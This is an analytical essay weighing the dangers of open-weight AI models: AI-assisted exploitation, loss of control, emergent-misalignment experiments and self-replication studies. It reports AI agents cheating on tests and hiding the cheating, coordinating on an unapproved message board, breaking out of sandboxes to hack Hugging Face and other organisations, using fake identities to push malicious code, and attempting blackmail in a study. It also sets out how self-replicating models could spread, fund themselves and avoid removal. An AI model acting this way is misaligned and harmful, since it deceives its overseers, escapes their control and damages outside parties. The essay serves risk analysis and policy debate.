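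Many separate break-ins would be expensive but not catastrophic. It would be much worse if one flaw in widely used software let an attacker into many organisations at once, before they had patched it. The damage would depend on how quickly attackers exploit the flaw compared with how quickly owners patch it. Suppose a million machines have a flaw and owners patch half of the remaining vulnerable machines each week (invented numbers again). An attacker who takes four weeks to build an exploit finds 62,500 machines still vulnerable, while one who takes a day finds about 906,000.

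AI is already helping attackers exploit software flaws faster. Anthropic's researchers gave a smaller version of GLM-5.3 public information about a recently disclosed flaw in Chrome and another known flaw. The model produced a working exploit after eight hours of work and 20 minutes of human attention, at a cost of $20.40, according to Kumari. Professionals supervised the model, and a beginner might not have succeeded. Still, the result fits a June 2026 warning from the cybersecurity agencies of the Five Eyes (the intelligence alliance of the United States, Britain, Canada, Australia and New Zealand). *Open-Weight Model Advances Make the Mythos Debate Moot* (Uren, 2026) summarises the warning as saying that AI is shrinking the time between the discovery of a flaw and its exploitation.

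Browsers usually update themselves within days, so Chrome is among the easier programs to protect. Power stations, waterworks and hospitals often run old equipment that can't be switched off to install a security update, and some of it no longer gets updates. An attack that cut off electricity or water to a large region for weeks could kill many people. The public tests don't establish whether open-weight models could carry out such an attack. The detailed results for GLM-5.2 and Kimi K3 come from tests on an ordinary corporate network, and an attacker who wants to cause lasting physical damage also has to understand the machinery and defeat its safety systems.

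Attackers' motives further reduce the risk. The head of Britain's National Cyber Security Centre said in June 2026 that hostile states were behind 75 per cent of cyberattacks on UK infrastructure, according to RUSI. States already employ skilled hackers, so they gain relatively little from open weights, and fear of retaliation gives them a reason to hold back. Criminal gangs want money, and a national blackout would earn them little and attract the police. They could still cause one by accident if an attack spread further than they intended.

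Open weights would make the most difference to people who want destruction but lack the skill to cause it, such as terrorist groups. *Mitigating Cyber Risk in the Age of Open-Weight LLMs* (2025) points out that well-resourced states and large corporations once carried out most sophisticated attacks, and that criminals who sell ready-made hacking tools had begun to change this before AI did. An open-weight model that could reliably complete long attacks against defended networks would take this change much further. GLM-5.3 can't yet do so in the published tests. But if open-weight models are seven months or even a year behind on long attacks, a successor could have the present abilities of GPT-6 Astra before the end of 2027, when many power and water companies will still be running the equipment they use now.

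## Whether misaligned open-weight agents are a serious danger outside the laboratories

Unlike terrorists and ransomware gangs, most people who run agents on open-weight models don't mean to do harm, but an agent may do something its operator never wanted and can't stop. Researchers disagree about how serious this danger is outside the laboratories, the companies that build the most advanced models. The clearest examples so far come from inside those companies.

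### Operators who take no precautions

Andrew Dickson makes the main case for worrying in *We Have No Plan for Preventing Loss of Control in Open Models*, a 2025 post on the forum LessWrong. He points out that research on controlling AI almost always assumes that the operator wants to stay in control and will take at least basic precautions. Researchers then ask which precautions are enough and which tests would reveal that a model is deceiving its developer.

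This assumption could fail if companies or governments were racing each other and neglected safety. Dickson thinks they would still have the money and the motive to take some precautions. He worries more about the individuals and organisations that build agents on open-weight models, because some of them will take no precautions. He expects that for every possible use of agents, however risky, somebody will try it, and he cites ChaosGPT as evidence. If an agent were capable enough, one failure anywhere could be catastrophic for everyone.

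Careless operators illustrate the argument better than ChaosGPT, because an operator who tells an agent to destroy humanity is misusing it. A hobbyist might let an agent trade overnight with real money, or a small firm might give an agent full administrator rights because restricting its access is tedious. With enough such operators, some agents will have broad permissions and no supervision.

But carelessness only gives an agent the opportunity to do catastrophic damage. The agent would also need the ability to do it and some tendency to act in ways that lead to it. Dickson's evidence for that tendency comes mostly from experiments in which researchers set out to find or produce bad behaviour.

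### Why many researchers see a laboratory problem

In August 2024 Dickson raised his worry with researchers at Constellation, an AI safety research centre. Most were much less concerned about open models than about the laboratories' own models. They argued that the strongest models appear in the laboratories first, so any tendency to escape control should appear there first too. That would give the world time to stop the release of open models with the same abilities, or to prepare for them.

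The blogger Scott Alexander defends a version of this view in *Open Questions On Open Weights* (Alexander, 2026). He estimates that closed models lead by about six months, compared with Epoch AI's estimate of four, and expects the lead to last. If closed models turn out to be aligned and open ones dangerous, people can use the closed models during those months to prepare. Even after that, he expects defenders to have the advantage over attackers. Misuse worries him more, though he expects governments to react to the first serious attacks. The programmer who blogs as antirez also thinks AI could escape its makers' control, but he thinks the danger lies with a few chief executives rather than with open models.

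In a reply to Dickson's post, a researcher who works on control techniques similarly argued that if at least some powerful developers have aligned or controlled their models, those models can defend against misaligned ones and compete with them for resources. *AI Researchers and Executives Continue to Underestimate the Near-Future Risks* (Dickson, 2026) quotes an exchange in which Daniel Kokotajlo, who worked on the *AI 2027* scenario, went further. He imagines that in 2028 a minor laboratory might release an open model equivalent to a closed one from February 2027. By then "an army of superintelligences" would be at work in the economy and the military, and would probably find and stop anyone using the open model to build a weapon. Kokotajlo said he was not confident of this.

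Dickson replies that this defence would need worldwide surveillance of AI users, which no country could impose alone and few AI leaders say they want. He also doubts the timing, because models can already give some help with biological weapons and the army of superintelligences doesn't exist. In a comment on another of his posts, *It Is Untenable That Near-Future AI Scenario Models Like “AI 2027”*, he adds that if the best models of early 2028 are frightening, the public would have equally capable models by early 2029, assuming a one-year lag.

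The disagreement is easier to see if the added risk is split into parts. Let $c$ be the chance that the strongest closed systems stay under control. Let $e$ be the chance that, in this case, an open-weight agent gets out of control and could cause a catastrophe if nothing stopped it. Let $d$ be the chance that the defenders fail to stop it. The risk of catastrophic loss of control that open weights add is then roughly

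$$r_L - b_L \approx c \times e \times d$$

With invented values of 70 per cent for $c$, 10 per cent for $e$ and 5 per cent for $d$, open weights add 0.35 percentage points to the risk of catastrophe. If the defenders fail half the time, open weights add 3.5 points. The added risk falls as the laboratories get worse at controlling their own systems. If $c$ is only 35 per cent, open weights add half as much, because a laboratory would probably already have caused the catastrophe. Someone who thinks the laboratories are very likely to fail therefore has less reason to worry about the risk that open weights add, even though the total risk is higher.

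Kokotajlo and Alexander's main claim is that $d$ is small. That seems plausible if closed models have a large lead in ability and their developers use them for defence. It is less plausible while the lead is a few months and most hospitals and small firms have no advanced model defending them. The size of $d$ also depends on whether people act on what the models find. As in computer security, a stronger model may find every flaw in a system, but the system stays vulnerable if its owner never installs the repairs.

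### How far scarce computing power helps

A model's weights are useless without computers to run them. Someone who wants instructions for a weapon needs very little computing power, but an agent that threatened to overpower governments would presumably need a lot, since it would have to compete with the much larger number of agents that companies and states can run. Scarce computing power therefore limits loss of control more than it limits biological misuse.

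RUSI puts the cost of renting hardware for one leading open-weight model at more than £30,000 a month, so a hundred such machines would cost over £3 million a month. A careless hobbyist would not pay that much, and a cloud company would probably notice if the bills went unpaid. An agent might get more hardware by theft or by copying itself, but it would need further abilities to do so.

The limit applies to a single agent that starts with one operator's machine. It is weaker if thousands of businesses run copies of the same faulty model, because those businesses have already paid for the computing power. The copies would still have to act together, or at least fail at about the same time, to do more damage than a series of separate accidents.

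The lead time also protects people less if old models can gain new abilities after release. Another reply to Dickson's post cites Meta's largest Llama 3 model, released in July 2024. By early 2025, developers could cheaply train such a model to reason at length with only about 1,000 examples, using a method that was not available when Meta published the weights. By the time a laboratory discovers a dangerous ability, it may therefore be too late to keep that ability out of open models, because the right training could bring it out in a model people have already downloaded.

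### Dickson's objections tested against 2026

The laboratory view depends on laboratories reporting what they find and on someone then stopping the open releases. Dickson gave four reasons to doubt this: laboratories might keep problems secret, nobody had agreed what would count as a serious problem, other developers would go on releasing models anyway, and governments had not committed to stopping them.

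He was too pessimistic about secrecy. OpenAI and Anthropic both disclosed that their models had broken into real organisations, and OpenAI had not released the model most involved in the Hugging Face intrusion. In September, OpenAI disclosed six more cases of unexpected or concerning behaviour and announced a new system for reporting them, according to The Indian Express' *How ‘rogue’ AI agents became a ‘warning shot’ about humans losing control*.

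However, the disclosures were slow and incomplete. OpenAI revealed at the Black Hat security conference, after the July intrusion, that its agents had been using unsanctioned message boards during training since May. If open-weight models are four months behind, a two-month delay in disclosure halves the warning time.

OpenAI let three outside researchers work on its premises for a total of six days, and they published their findings as *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026). Two came from METR, a non-profit that tests AI systems, and the third from Redwood Research, which studies how to control them. Greenblatt (2026) explains in a summary of the report that their agreement with OpenAI did not cover whether the company's safeguards had worked, how far the intrusion went or whether the planned fixes were adequate.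 A critic in the report's LessWrong discussion wanted investigators to have access like that of the US agency that investigates plane crashes, with legislation to require it after severe incidents. METR now wants outsiders to look for the root causes of such incidents, including the training runs that encouraged the behaviour, according to The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root cause investigations*.

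The UK AI Security Institute did better when it lost control of agents in its own tests. It published a 35-page technical report within a week of noticing the problem, according to *The British Government's AI Security Institute Also Lost Control*. But the Institute is a public body with no model to sell, so its example may be a poor guide to what companies will do.

Dickson's doubt about a threshold still seems justified. By September 2026 the heads of OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI were all calling for slower development, and OpenAI had called the Hugging Face intrusion a "warning shot". But commentators still disagreed about whether the agents had gone out of control, and none of this settled what behaviour in a laboratory should stop an open release. Even those who replied to Dickson in favour of a limit disagreed about what it should be. One proposed stopping before models could fully replicate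 and adapt without help, while another preferred a limit on training compute, because a model may have abilities it has not yet shown.

An incident at one laboratory doesn't automatically stop releases elsewhere. Moonshot published Kimi K3's weights on 27 July, about a week after OpenAI disclosed the intrusion, and Z.ai announced GLM-5.3 in August. The agents that broke into Hugging Face were OpenAI's, so these decisions don't prove that either company ignored a warning about its own model.

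Dickson concludes from this that once the public has one powerful open model, the danger is about the same as if every model of that class were open. If he is right, American promotion adds little to the danger as long as Chinese companies publish models that are just as good. His argument then supports worldwide limits much more than limits on American companies alone. It doesn't cover promotion that leads businesses to run many more agents.

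US regulation has moved in the direction Dickson feared. The Week's *How worried should we be about rogue AI agents?* notes that the testing scheme the administration was finalising in August 2026 is voluntary, and the scheme reportedly exempts open models. Alexander notes that some officials dislike open weights because the best ones are Chinese, but have stopped short of asking for a full ban. Concern about Chinese models would not lead them to restrict an American model whose agents were hard to control.

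The laboratories gave some warning in 2026, but it had little visible effect on open releases, and the lead time is useful only if people act on it.

### How open-weight models behave in experiments

Whether open-weight agents are dangerous also depends on how the models behave. *Emergent Misalignment* (Betley, Tan and colleagues, 2025) provides the best-known evidence that a user can make a model misaligned by accident. The researchers fine-tuned models on 6,000 examples in which a user asks for coding help and the assistant supplies insecure code without saying so. They then asked the models questions unrelated to code, such as what they would do as ruler of the world.

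After training on insecure code, GPT-4o gave misaligned answers to a selected set of questions about 20 per cent of the time. Some answers praised Nazis or recommended that AI enslave humans. The original GPT-4o gave almost no such answers. GPT-4o is closed, but the same data affected open-weight models at lower rates, most clearly Qwen2.5-Coder-32B-Instruct. Training on secure code did not have this effect. Neither did training on the same insecure code when the user in the examples had asked for it for a security class, so the apparent intention behind the examples seems to matter more than the faulty code.

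*Model Organisms for Emergent Misalignment* (Turner, Soligo and colleagues, 2025) shows that other training data is better at causing emergent misalignment in open-weight models. The researchers trained models from the Qwen, Llama and Gemma families on bad medical advice, risky financial advice or encouragement to take up dangerous sports.

| Open-weight model | Training data | Misaligned answers to unrelated questions |
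|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-Coder-32B | Insecure code | About 6% |
| Qwen2.5-14B | Bad advice on one narrow subject | Up to about 40% |

The effect appeared even in a model with only half a billion weights, small enough to run on a phone. A company could plausibly train a model on poor advice without realising it, for instance by using old customer service records. But the experiments used entirely bad data, which a company would rarely do. The researchers measured what the models said in conversation, and a chatbot that recommends enslaving humans, though clearly faulty, may not pursue that aim when someone asks it to process invoices.

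The fault is also fairly easy to repair. *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment* (Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues at OpenAI, 2025) found that further training on a few hundred harmless examples restored good behaviour. However, an operator who never tests the model may not discover that it needs repair.

Anthropic's *Agentic Misalignment* (2025) compares 16 open and closed models as agents in charge of email at an invented company. In one scenario, the model learned that an executive was having an affair and planned to replace it. DeepSeek-R1, which is open-weight, tried to blackmail him in 79 per cent of runs, and Anthropic's own closed model, Claude Opus 4, did so in 96 per cent, which suggests that the tendency wasn't peculiar to open-weight models. Anthropic had designed the scenario to leave the model few other ways to avoid replacement, and said it knew of no such behaviour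 in real use, so the rates don't predict how often a company's email assistant will attempt blackmail.

In a more ordinary example, GLM-5.3 cheated in Irregular's tests by breaking a rule to get a correct answer, which is a mild form of what OpenAI's agents did in the summer of 2026. Training that rewards results can also reward cheating, so open-weight developers may reproduce this problem as they copy the methods behind the best closed agents.

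None of these experiments shows that published open-weight models are generally more misaligned than closed ones.

### What happened when laboratory agents exceeded their authority

The most serious case is still the intrusion at Hugging Face. Between 7 and 13 July 2026, about 1,200 OpenAI agents were working in separate sandboxes (closed environments for running software) on the hacking challenges in ExploitGym. According to Greenblatt, one agent determined that its task had no legitimate solution and, on 8 July, set up an unapproved message board. More than 50 agents posted on it within a few hours. They quickly worked out a way to cheat on every task, then spent days trying to disguise the cheating as honest work.

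The attack on Hugging Face grew out of this effort, and about 700 agents joined it. The reason they gave most often in their written reasoning was to learn how the scoring program worked so that they could trick it. The investigators found that the agents rarely seemed motivated to deceive people. Most of the activity came from an unreleased model that the investigators call the "highly-persistent internal model", and about 5 per cent came from GPT-5.6 Sol.

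The attack on Hugging Face is evidence that copies of a model can fail together when they can communicate, which affects how the risk grows with the number of agents. One agent's discovery spread, and more than half of the 1,200 agents took part. If each had independently had a one-in-1,000 chance of attacking, about one would have done so. Some agents did not take part, and the LessWrong discussion of *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior* quotes one of them calling the attack malicious.

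Agents at thousands of separate firms would normally have no shared message board, but they could still come across each other on public websites, as two agents did during the UK AI Security Institute's tests. Mint's *A user’s guide to the universe of rogue AI bots* describes how one left a file on GitHub, a site where programmers share code, proposing rules that would let both continue hacking. The arrangement worked until one agent locked the other out. This was far more limited coordination than hundreds of agents dividing up an attack.

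The Institute's tests, from 25 to 28 July, involved Anthropic's Mythos 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol. In the most serious incident, an agent running Mythos 5 invented online identities and used them to press a volunteer programmer to accept malicious code into a real project, which it had mistaken for part of the test. The agent had earlier ruled out another attack because that attack would cause real-world harm. It wavered over whether it was in a simulation, concluded that it was on the real GitHub, and continued. The Institute said it had never seen risks from autonomy and deception "manifest this clearly, in the real world", as Constantin (2026) reports in *More AI agents escaped their tests, OpenAI and UK reveal*.

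Anthropic also found that its models had started hacking real organisations on three occasions, after Irregular, which was running the tests, gave them internet access by mistake. Irregular had made the same mistake with some of OpenAI's models, and one of them broke into a real target.

All these agents ran on the laboratories' own closed models, so the incidents did not depend on published weights. This supports the view that loss of control will appear in laboratories first. OpenAI had the agents on machines it controlled, so it could give the investigators about 1,300 transcripts that included the agents' written reasoning. The developer of a published model could not do this for agents run by other people. If 1,200 agents had belonged to 1,200 small firms, investigators would have had to find each firm, and some might not have kept their records.

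OpenAI had control of the machines but did not use it promptly, and its own systems remained compromised after 13 July. If one of the best-funded laboratories can miss this in agents it is specifically testing for hacking ability, a small company is unlikely to do better.

But a small company is unlikely to recreate the conditions of the incident. OpenAI gave its agents hacking tasks, some of them practically impossible, and relaxed safeguards that its customers would normally have. An agent that answers questions about parcel deliveries has less reason to attack anything and fewer tools to do it with. The operators most likely to repeat the incident with open weights are probably security researchers and hobbyists who test a model like GLM-5.3 on hacking challenges in a homemade sandbox. They are far fewer than the businesses using chatbots, but their agents would be more dangerous.

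There is less evidence from outside the laboratories. Mint mentions an agent that, in February, published a derogatory post about a programmer who had refused its code. *Rogue AI* (Furze, 2026) refers to an Asia-Pacific government that lost 2,500 personnel records to "a swarm of open-source agents". Furze includes this among the recent alarming cases, though he thinks none of them involved a truly rogue AI. The theft is the more serious of the two incidents, but it is evidence of misalignment only if nobody told the agents to take the records; if a hacker sent them, it was misuse. So far, no well-documented case shows an open-weight agent causing major harm that its operator didn't intend. Such cases would also be harder to discover than those at OpenAI, since an embarrassed firm may say nothing.

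### Whether the agents were misaligned or badly set up

Some critics think these incidents are better evidence about the companies than about the agents. Techdirt's *AI Agents Are Not Going “Rogue”* (2026) calls the word "rogue" an unhelpful anthropomorphism that hides the important issues. In September, OpenAI reported that agents had got into outside databases, including some belonging to the Australian and US governments, when they couldn't finish their tasks. Higgins argues in *There are no “rogue” AI agents* (2026) that OpenAI doesn't appear to have restricted the agents from doing this, and that talk of rogue agents lets the company avoid responsibility for its own mistake.

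The most detailed sceptical account, an article in Breakthrough Journal, accepts that the Hugging Face agents broke instructions and covered up their cheating. It attributes this to training that had rewarded cheating when it went unnoticed. OpenAI then gave the agents impossible tasks and huge amounts of computing power in a poorly secured sandbox, with the usual safeguards off. The article finds no clear evidence of dangerous misalignment in commercial models "subject to reasonable safeguards". It also argues that the idea of misalignment is incoherent, because people call a model misaligned both when it obeys a request for a bioweapon and when it disobeys an instruction not to hack a website.

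The complaint that "misalignment" is incoherent is fair when people use the word loosely, but not when it means pursuing ends that neither the developer nor the operator intended. Under that definition, a model that helps its user make a weapon may be doing what the user wants, in which case the harm is misuse.

The critics are probably right that the agents had no plans of their own beyond passing the test. But an agent can be dangerous without such plans. It may be enough that it keeps pursuing a badly specified goal after a sensible person would have stopped. *Measuring the Tendency of AI Agents to Go Rogue* (2026) compares the agents to a genie that grants wishes literally, and gives the example of an agent that cancels a phone plan when asked to save money on it.

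Poor set-up does not explain everything either. Higgins's point about missing restrictions may hold for the government databases, but at Hugging Face the agents first had to hack out of a sandbox that had no direct internet access. The Mythos 5 agent had internet access, but it continued its deception after concluding that the consequences were real. Better barriers would have prevented both incidents, and better-behaved models probably would have too. This is partly why Haggstrom, in *Going rogue*, calls the Hugging Face intrusion the clearest warning so far that AI may be approaching catastrophically dangerous levels. In *The Hugging Face attack surprised me*, one of the outside investigators also calls it a major warning shot.

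The sceptical explanation, that dangerous behaviour comes from careless set-up, is hardly more comforting for open weights, because anyone can download the weights and set up an agent. Breakthrough Journal's reassurance depends on reasonable safeguards. A closed developer can impose these on all its customers, but the operator of an open-weight agent has to choose them. The explanation does suggest an easier remedy than solving alignment, because hosting companies and makers of agent software could supply sandboxes and sensible permissions by default. Most small firms would probably keep those defaults, though the people Dickson worries about could still turn them off.

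None of the 2026 incidents involved an agent that nobody could shut down. In *Clarifying types of rogue AI activity*, Sourbut (2026) distinguishes breaking into other people's systems and breaking out of a sandbox, which have both happened, from full escape, which remains hypothetical. OpenAI's agents reached Hugging Face's servers, but their models still ran on hardware that OpenAI could switch off. To escape fully, a closed model would have to get a copy of its own weights out of the company. An open-weight agent could download its weights, although it would still need somewhere to run and a way to stay there.

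## What tests of self-replicating models show

In autonomous replication, an agent copies a working model to new machines, and the copies carry on without human help. This connects misuse with loss of control, because whoever starts it, whether a criminal or a curious hobbyist, may be unable to stop it. An agent could also start copying itself while doing some other task.

Open weights remove one of the main obstacles to self-replication, because an agent running on a closed model would first have to steal the model's weights. *Personality self-replicators*, a post on the Alignment Forum, points out that this is hard because the files are very large and some laboratories have started guarding against theft. The agent could instead copy everything except the model. The files that define an agent built with OpenClaw, a popular agent framework, take up only about 50 kilobytes. But each copy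 would still have to send its requests to the model developer's service, perhaps through stolen accounts, and the developer could cut it off. An agent running on open weights doesn't depend on such a service.

### Tests from 2024 to mid-2026

In December 2024, researchers at Fudan University reported that two open-weight models, Meta's Llama 3.1 70B and Alibaba's Qwen2.5 72B, had copied themselves. The researchers gave the models tools for operating a computer and told them to replicate, according to Live Science's *AI can now replicate itself*. Llama made a separate working copy in 50 per cent of trials and Qwen in 90 per cent. When files were missing or programs conflicted, the models often worked around the problem, for example by restarting the system.

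The researchers said that AI had crossed a "red line", but the models already had access to the machines they copied themselves to, so they didn't have to break in or pay for computing. *Have frontier AI systems surpassed the self-replicating red line?*, a commentary on the study, notes that the result fell short of METR's threshold for autonomous replication, though it showed that the models could recover from errors.

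In 2025 Black, Cooper Stickland and colleagues at the UK AI Security Institute introduced RepliBench, a set of 86 tasks that covers more of the process. They divided replication into obtaining resources, stealing the model's weights from its developer, installing copies on new machines and keeping those copies running. The best models of the time were good at tasks such as using a cloud provider's website, but they struggled to install copies and keep access to the machines. Black and colleagues concluded that none of the models posed a credible threat yet. A model whose weights are already public can skip the theft stage.

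Models have since become much better at breaking into the machines they copy themselves to. *Language Models Can Autonomously Hack and Self-Replicate* (2026), from the non-profit Palisade Research, describes three open-weight Qwen models that each found a flaw in a server, broke in, and installed a working copy of themselves. The copies then did the same to new servers. In one run, a Qwen model with 27 billion weights copied itself from the United States to Canada, Finland and India, taking about 50 minutes for each successful move, according to The Decoder's *AI agents can now hack computers and copy themselves*.

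Palisade also tested closed models. Live Science's *AI self-replication hacks 'no longer purely theoretical,' study finds* reports that in a year, the success rate rose from 6 to 81 per cent for Anthropic's models and from 0 to 33 per cent for OpenAI's. Outside a test, these models wouldn't have their own weights to copy, so the figures are more useful as a forecast of what open-weight models will be able to do once they catch up.

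The servers were easy targets because the researchers had planted security flaws in them (Euronews, 2026). Jamieson O'Reilly, a specialist in offensive hacking, compared such test environments to "soft jelly" in Futurism's *Researchers Alarmed by AI That Can Self-Replicate Into Another Machine*, and said the results might look far less frightening in a company with even moderate monitoring. He also pointed out that ordinary malware has copied itself between computers for decades. But Palisade's director, Jeffrey Ladish, thinks the world is quickly approaching the point where nobody could shut down a rogue AI.

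A University of Toronto group has tested weaker models to learn whether small, free ones are too unreliable to attack whole networks. The group reports on its website, CleverHans, that they could drive a computer worm (a program that spreads by itself from machine to machine). Import AI (2026), a newsletter by an Anthropic co-founder, reports that full attacks succeeded about 37 per cent of the time. A worm can spread despite frequent failures because a copy that fails against one machine can try another.

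These tests all measure ability. The researchers told the models to replicate or built a system for that purpose, so the success rates don't show how likely a model is to replicate when its operator has asked for something else.

### Anthropic's study of October 2026

On 12 October 2026, Anthropic published a study of whether models could spread through cheap household devices, which tend to have poor security. Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic warns of self-replicating AI worm threat that doesn't need data centers* describes the study's three separate experiments in detail.

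| What Anthropic tested | Model | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Getting a model to run on unfamiliar hardware | Qwen3.5-9B | Worked on eight of nine types of hardware |
| Running one model across 15 Android television boxes | Gemma4-26B-A4B | 0.39 tokens a second |
| Spreading through eight emulated Android devices | GLM-5.2 | Reached all eight in four of five trials, and seven in the other |

The television boxes cost about $55 each. None could hold the whole model, so each did part of the computation and passed the result to the next. Together they produced 0.39 tokens a second, so a 500-word answer would take nearly half an hour.

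The emulated devices were software imitations of Android devices, running in Google's cloud. Anthropic left them without password protection, so the agent didn't have to get past any security. GLM-5.2 also didn't copy itself. It has 744 billion weights and takes up more than a terabyte, far too much for the devices. Instead, it ran on a separate server and installed a much smaller model, Llama 3.1 8B, on each device. Whoever controlled that server could have stopped the spread by switching the server off.

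GLM-5.2 was the only open-weight model in the study that completed the sequence alone. The smaller ones completed it only when GLM-5.2 directed them. They could also ask a larger model for help, but didn't do so effectively.

Hardware probably explains why this seems to conflict with Palisade's result, in which a model with only 27 billion weights hacked through a chain of servers in May. Palisade's targets had enough computing power to run the full model, whereas Anthropic was interested in devices that could run only a small model or a fraction of a larger one. Small open-weight models can already replicate between badly secured servers, but no published test shows one doing so unaided across cheap consumer devices.

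Anthropic also found that copies did better when they inherited notes from earlier attempts. In one test, Qwen3.5-9B's success rate rose from 45 per cent in the first generation to as high as 84 per cent in later ones, according to Scripps News' *AI could soon spread through cheap smart devices, Anthropic warns*. The weights stayed the same throughout. A developer that tests only one fresh copy of a model before release would miss this kind of improvement.

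### The projection for the end of 2026

Anthropic expects the gap between small and large models to close soon. It used past progress on the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines results from many benchmarks, to project that a model with about 30 billion weights could match GLM-5.2 by the end of 2026. It said small self-replicating models "may be possible soon after", as quoted in Digital Trends' *Anthropic warns of imminent self-replicating AI*.

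Small models are improving quickly, so they may well reach GLM-5.2's score around then, but that score may not be the right threshold. Only one open-weight model passed the test, and a somewhat weaker model that Anthropic didn't try might have passed too. On the other hand, a small model could match GLM-5.2 on benchmarks and still lose track of a long task. Better small models would also still run slowly on cheap hardware. At the speeds Anthropic measured on the television boxes, setting up a model on a new host would take 28 to 51 hours with Qwen3.5-9B and 71 to 150 hours with Gemma4-26B-A4B.

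Anthropic again has a commercial interest in the conclusion, since it is warning about competitors' open-weight models. Ciaran Martin, who used to run Britain's National Cyber Security Centre, called the study an interesting technical paper with more than a hint of "vendor exaggeration", according to Global News' *Rogue AI models could self-replicate in your smart ovens or TVs*. Ravid Shwartz Ziv is a researcher at Meta, which publishes model weights and so has the opposite interest. In a post quoted in Townhall's *Anthropic Says AI Models May Soon Replicate Across Household Devices* (2026), he also called the engineering interesting, but objected that running a slow model on cheap hardware is not evidence of AI worms spreading in the real world.

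The critics are right about that, and Anthropic acknowledges that it made access easy and has not yet seen a full rogue replicator. But Palisade and the Toronto group, which don't sell models, both tested the hacking that Anthropic left out. Together, the three studies make it look plausible that a small open-weight model will copy itself within the next year or so, at least onto neglected machines. Jessica Ji, an analyst at Georgetown University, is more cautious. She told Global News that the likelihood is unknown: "it's not zero, but nor is it guaranteed".

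A self-replicating model would not have to be Chinese. Two of the small models in Anthropic's experiments, Gemma and Llama, came from American companies. Small models are also the most affordable for a small business to run on its own machines, so promoting adoption could encourage developers to improve small models.

### What a replicator would need to cause a catastrophe

A replicating model could do a great deal of damage without threatening civilisation. GovAI's *Assessing the Risk of AI Enabled Computer Worms* asked a small group of experts what would happen if the ability to make such worms became widely available. Under that assumption, their median estimate of the chance of an attack causing at least $10 billion of damage in 2026 roughly tripled, and expected damage rose to tens of billions of dollars a year. These estimates are very uncertain, and they concern financial damage from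 crime. To kill large numbers of people or overpower governments, a replicator would need far more computing power than it started with, a way to pay for or steal it, and enough time before people removed it.

Scarce computing power would limit a self-replicating model that ran only on household devices, even if it spread to millions of them. Anthropic considered a fleet the size of Kimwolf, a botnet (a network of hijacked devices) that infected more than two million machines, mostly cheap Android television boxes. At 15 devices per copy, the fleet could run about 133,000 copies of Gemma4-26B-A4B. Together, those copies would do as much work as roughly 40 Nvidia H100 chips, which fit in about five servers.

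Tom's Hardware adds that infecting two million devices would take about 6,300 years of agents' work, but the copies would work at the same time, so the elapsed time would be much shorter. One copy would become about 131,000 after 17 doublings. If each doubling took 71 to 150 hours, that would take about seven to fifteen weeks, assuming every attempt worked and nobody removed any copies.

Both conditions are unrealistic. A copy spread over 15 boxes is also fragile. If each box had a 5 per cent chance of being unplugged on a given day (an invented rate), all 15 would stay on all day less than half the time. The copy might recover by moving the work to other boxes, but this would slow it down further.

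A replicator that broke into data centres wouldn't have these problems. Anthropic mentions this as another form that replication might take, according to Cybernews' *Self-replicating AI models could soon usurp your fridge, Anthropic warns*. But data centres have better defences than television boxes, and their owners would probably notice unauthorised use of their expensive chips.

**Income.** An agent that can't steal enough computing power would have to buy it. TechRadar's *AI model ‘self-replication’ is only months away, Anthropic says* reports Anthropic's suggestion that a replicator could sell its services on a freelancing site. Honest work would probably earn little, because customers can already rent the same open-weight model from a hosting company, and a model running on television boxes would be extremely slow. Fraud might earn more, but it would attract complaints, and banks and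 cloud companies could close the accounts involved. A human accomplice with a bank account would make all of this much easier.

Models are harder to hide than ordinary malware because they are far larger. At two bytes a weight, the Qwen model that spread across four countries is about 54 gigabytes. O'Reilly thinks a hacker who sent 100 gigabytes through a company's network for every new machine would almost certainly get caught. Households don't monitor their networks as companies do, but Anthropic says internet providers could notice streaming boxes downloading files of several gigabytes. A self-replicating model could attract less attention by spreading more slowly, but that would give people more time to find it.

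Zhengxiong Li, a computer scientist at the University of Colorado Denver, told Global News that there may be "no single place to shut it down" if a model runs across many devices. Bruce Schneier, a security expert, told Scripps News that people can still stop such a model by turning the power off, because "it runs on electricity".

Schneier is right about any one device, but Li is worried about finding every infected device. The owner of an infected television box may not know that anything is wrong. Schneier says that many cheap devices can't receive security updates, so a device could be infected again the day after its owner removed a copy. Removing copies in several countries would also require their governments to cooperate.

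Still, people could stop a replicator without finding every copy at once. Suppose a copy takes $T$ days to make another copy and lasts $L$ days on average before someone removes it or the device fails. Each copy then produces about

$$R = \frac{L}{T}$$

new copies. The population grows if $R$ is above 1 and shrinks if it is below 1, as with an infectious disease. If making a copy takes four days and each copy lasts ten, $R$ is 2.5 and the replicator spreads. If people remove copies after three days on average, $R$ is 0.75 and it dies out. A worm that copies itself in seconds leaves almost no time for this, but one that needs several days for each new host does.

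This could change if the copies adapted to avoid removal. Biological populations do so through mutation and selection, and in *Self-Replicating Language Models*, Hintze (2026) found that small language models can evolve this way too. But selection also favoured lower mutation rates, and a model, unlike an organism, can reduce its rate to zero, which may limit how far it evolves. Training offspring is not yet technically or economically feasible for large models. Inherited notes of the kind Anthropic tested are an easier way to adapt, because a copy can pass on what it has learned without training.

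For now, an agent acting alone would have trouble with most of these steps, but a criminal group could supply the money and servers and choose the targets. People could also run a large open-weight model on hidden servers and use it to direct ordinary malware, which would avoid the worst limits of cheap devices. The near-term danger from replication is therefore mostly misuse. Replication becomes a larger source of loss of control as models learn to do more of this work without people.

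## Which risk leaves time to respond, and what policy follows

A government deciding which risk of open weights to tackle first should consider how much warning each would give, as well as how large it is. People can respond to a danger that starts small after it does some damage, but they have to prepare in advance for one that arrives all at once. Scott Alexander's August 2026 essay on open weights centers on this difference. He finds misuse the more troubling effect of open weights, but he wants people to save their political influence for the threat of a hostile superintelligence, an AI far more capable than any human.

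### Alexander's argument for waiting

In *Open Questions On Open Weights*, Alexander argues that people resent even small sacrifices to prepare for a disaster but demand drastic measures once it has begun. His examples are the attacks of 11 September 2001, Covid-19 and the Hugging Face intrusion. Campaigning for early action therefore uses up a lot of goodwill. He thinks it is worth doing only if acting after the first small disaster, which he calls a "foreshock", would be too late.

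If a superintelligence were hostile, it would be too late to respond once it attacked. Alexander expects such a system to conceal its aims until it could win with one sudden strike, as Japan tried at Pearl Harbor, and to judge the moment better than Japan did. Researchers might also need years to work out how to align it, and they would have to start before the strike.

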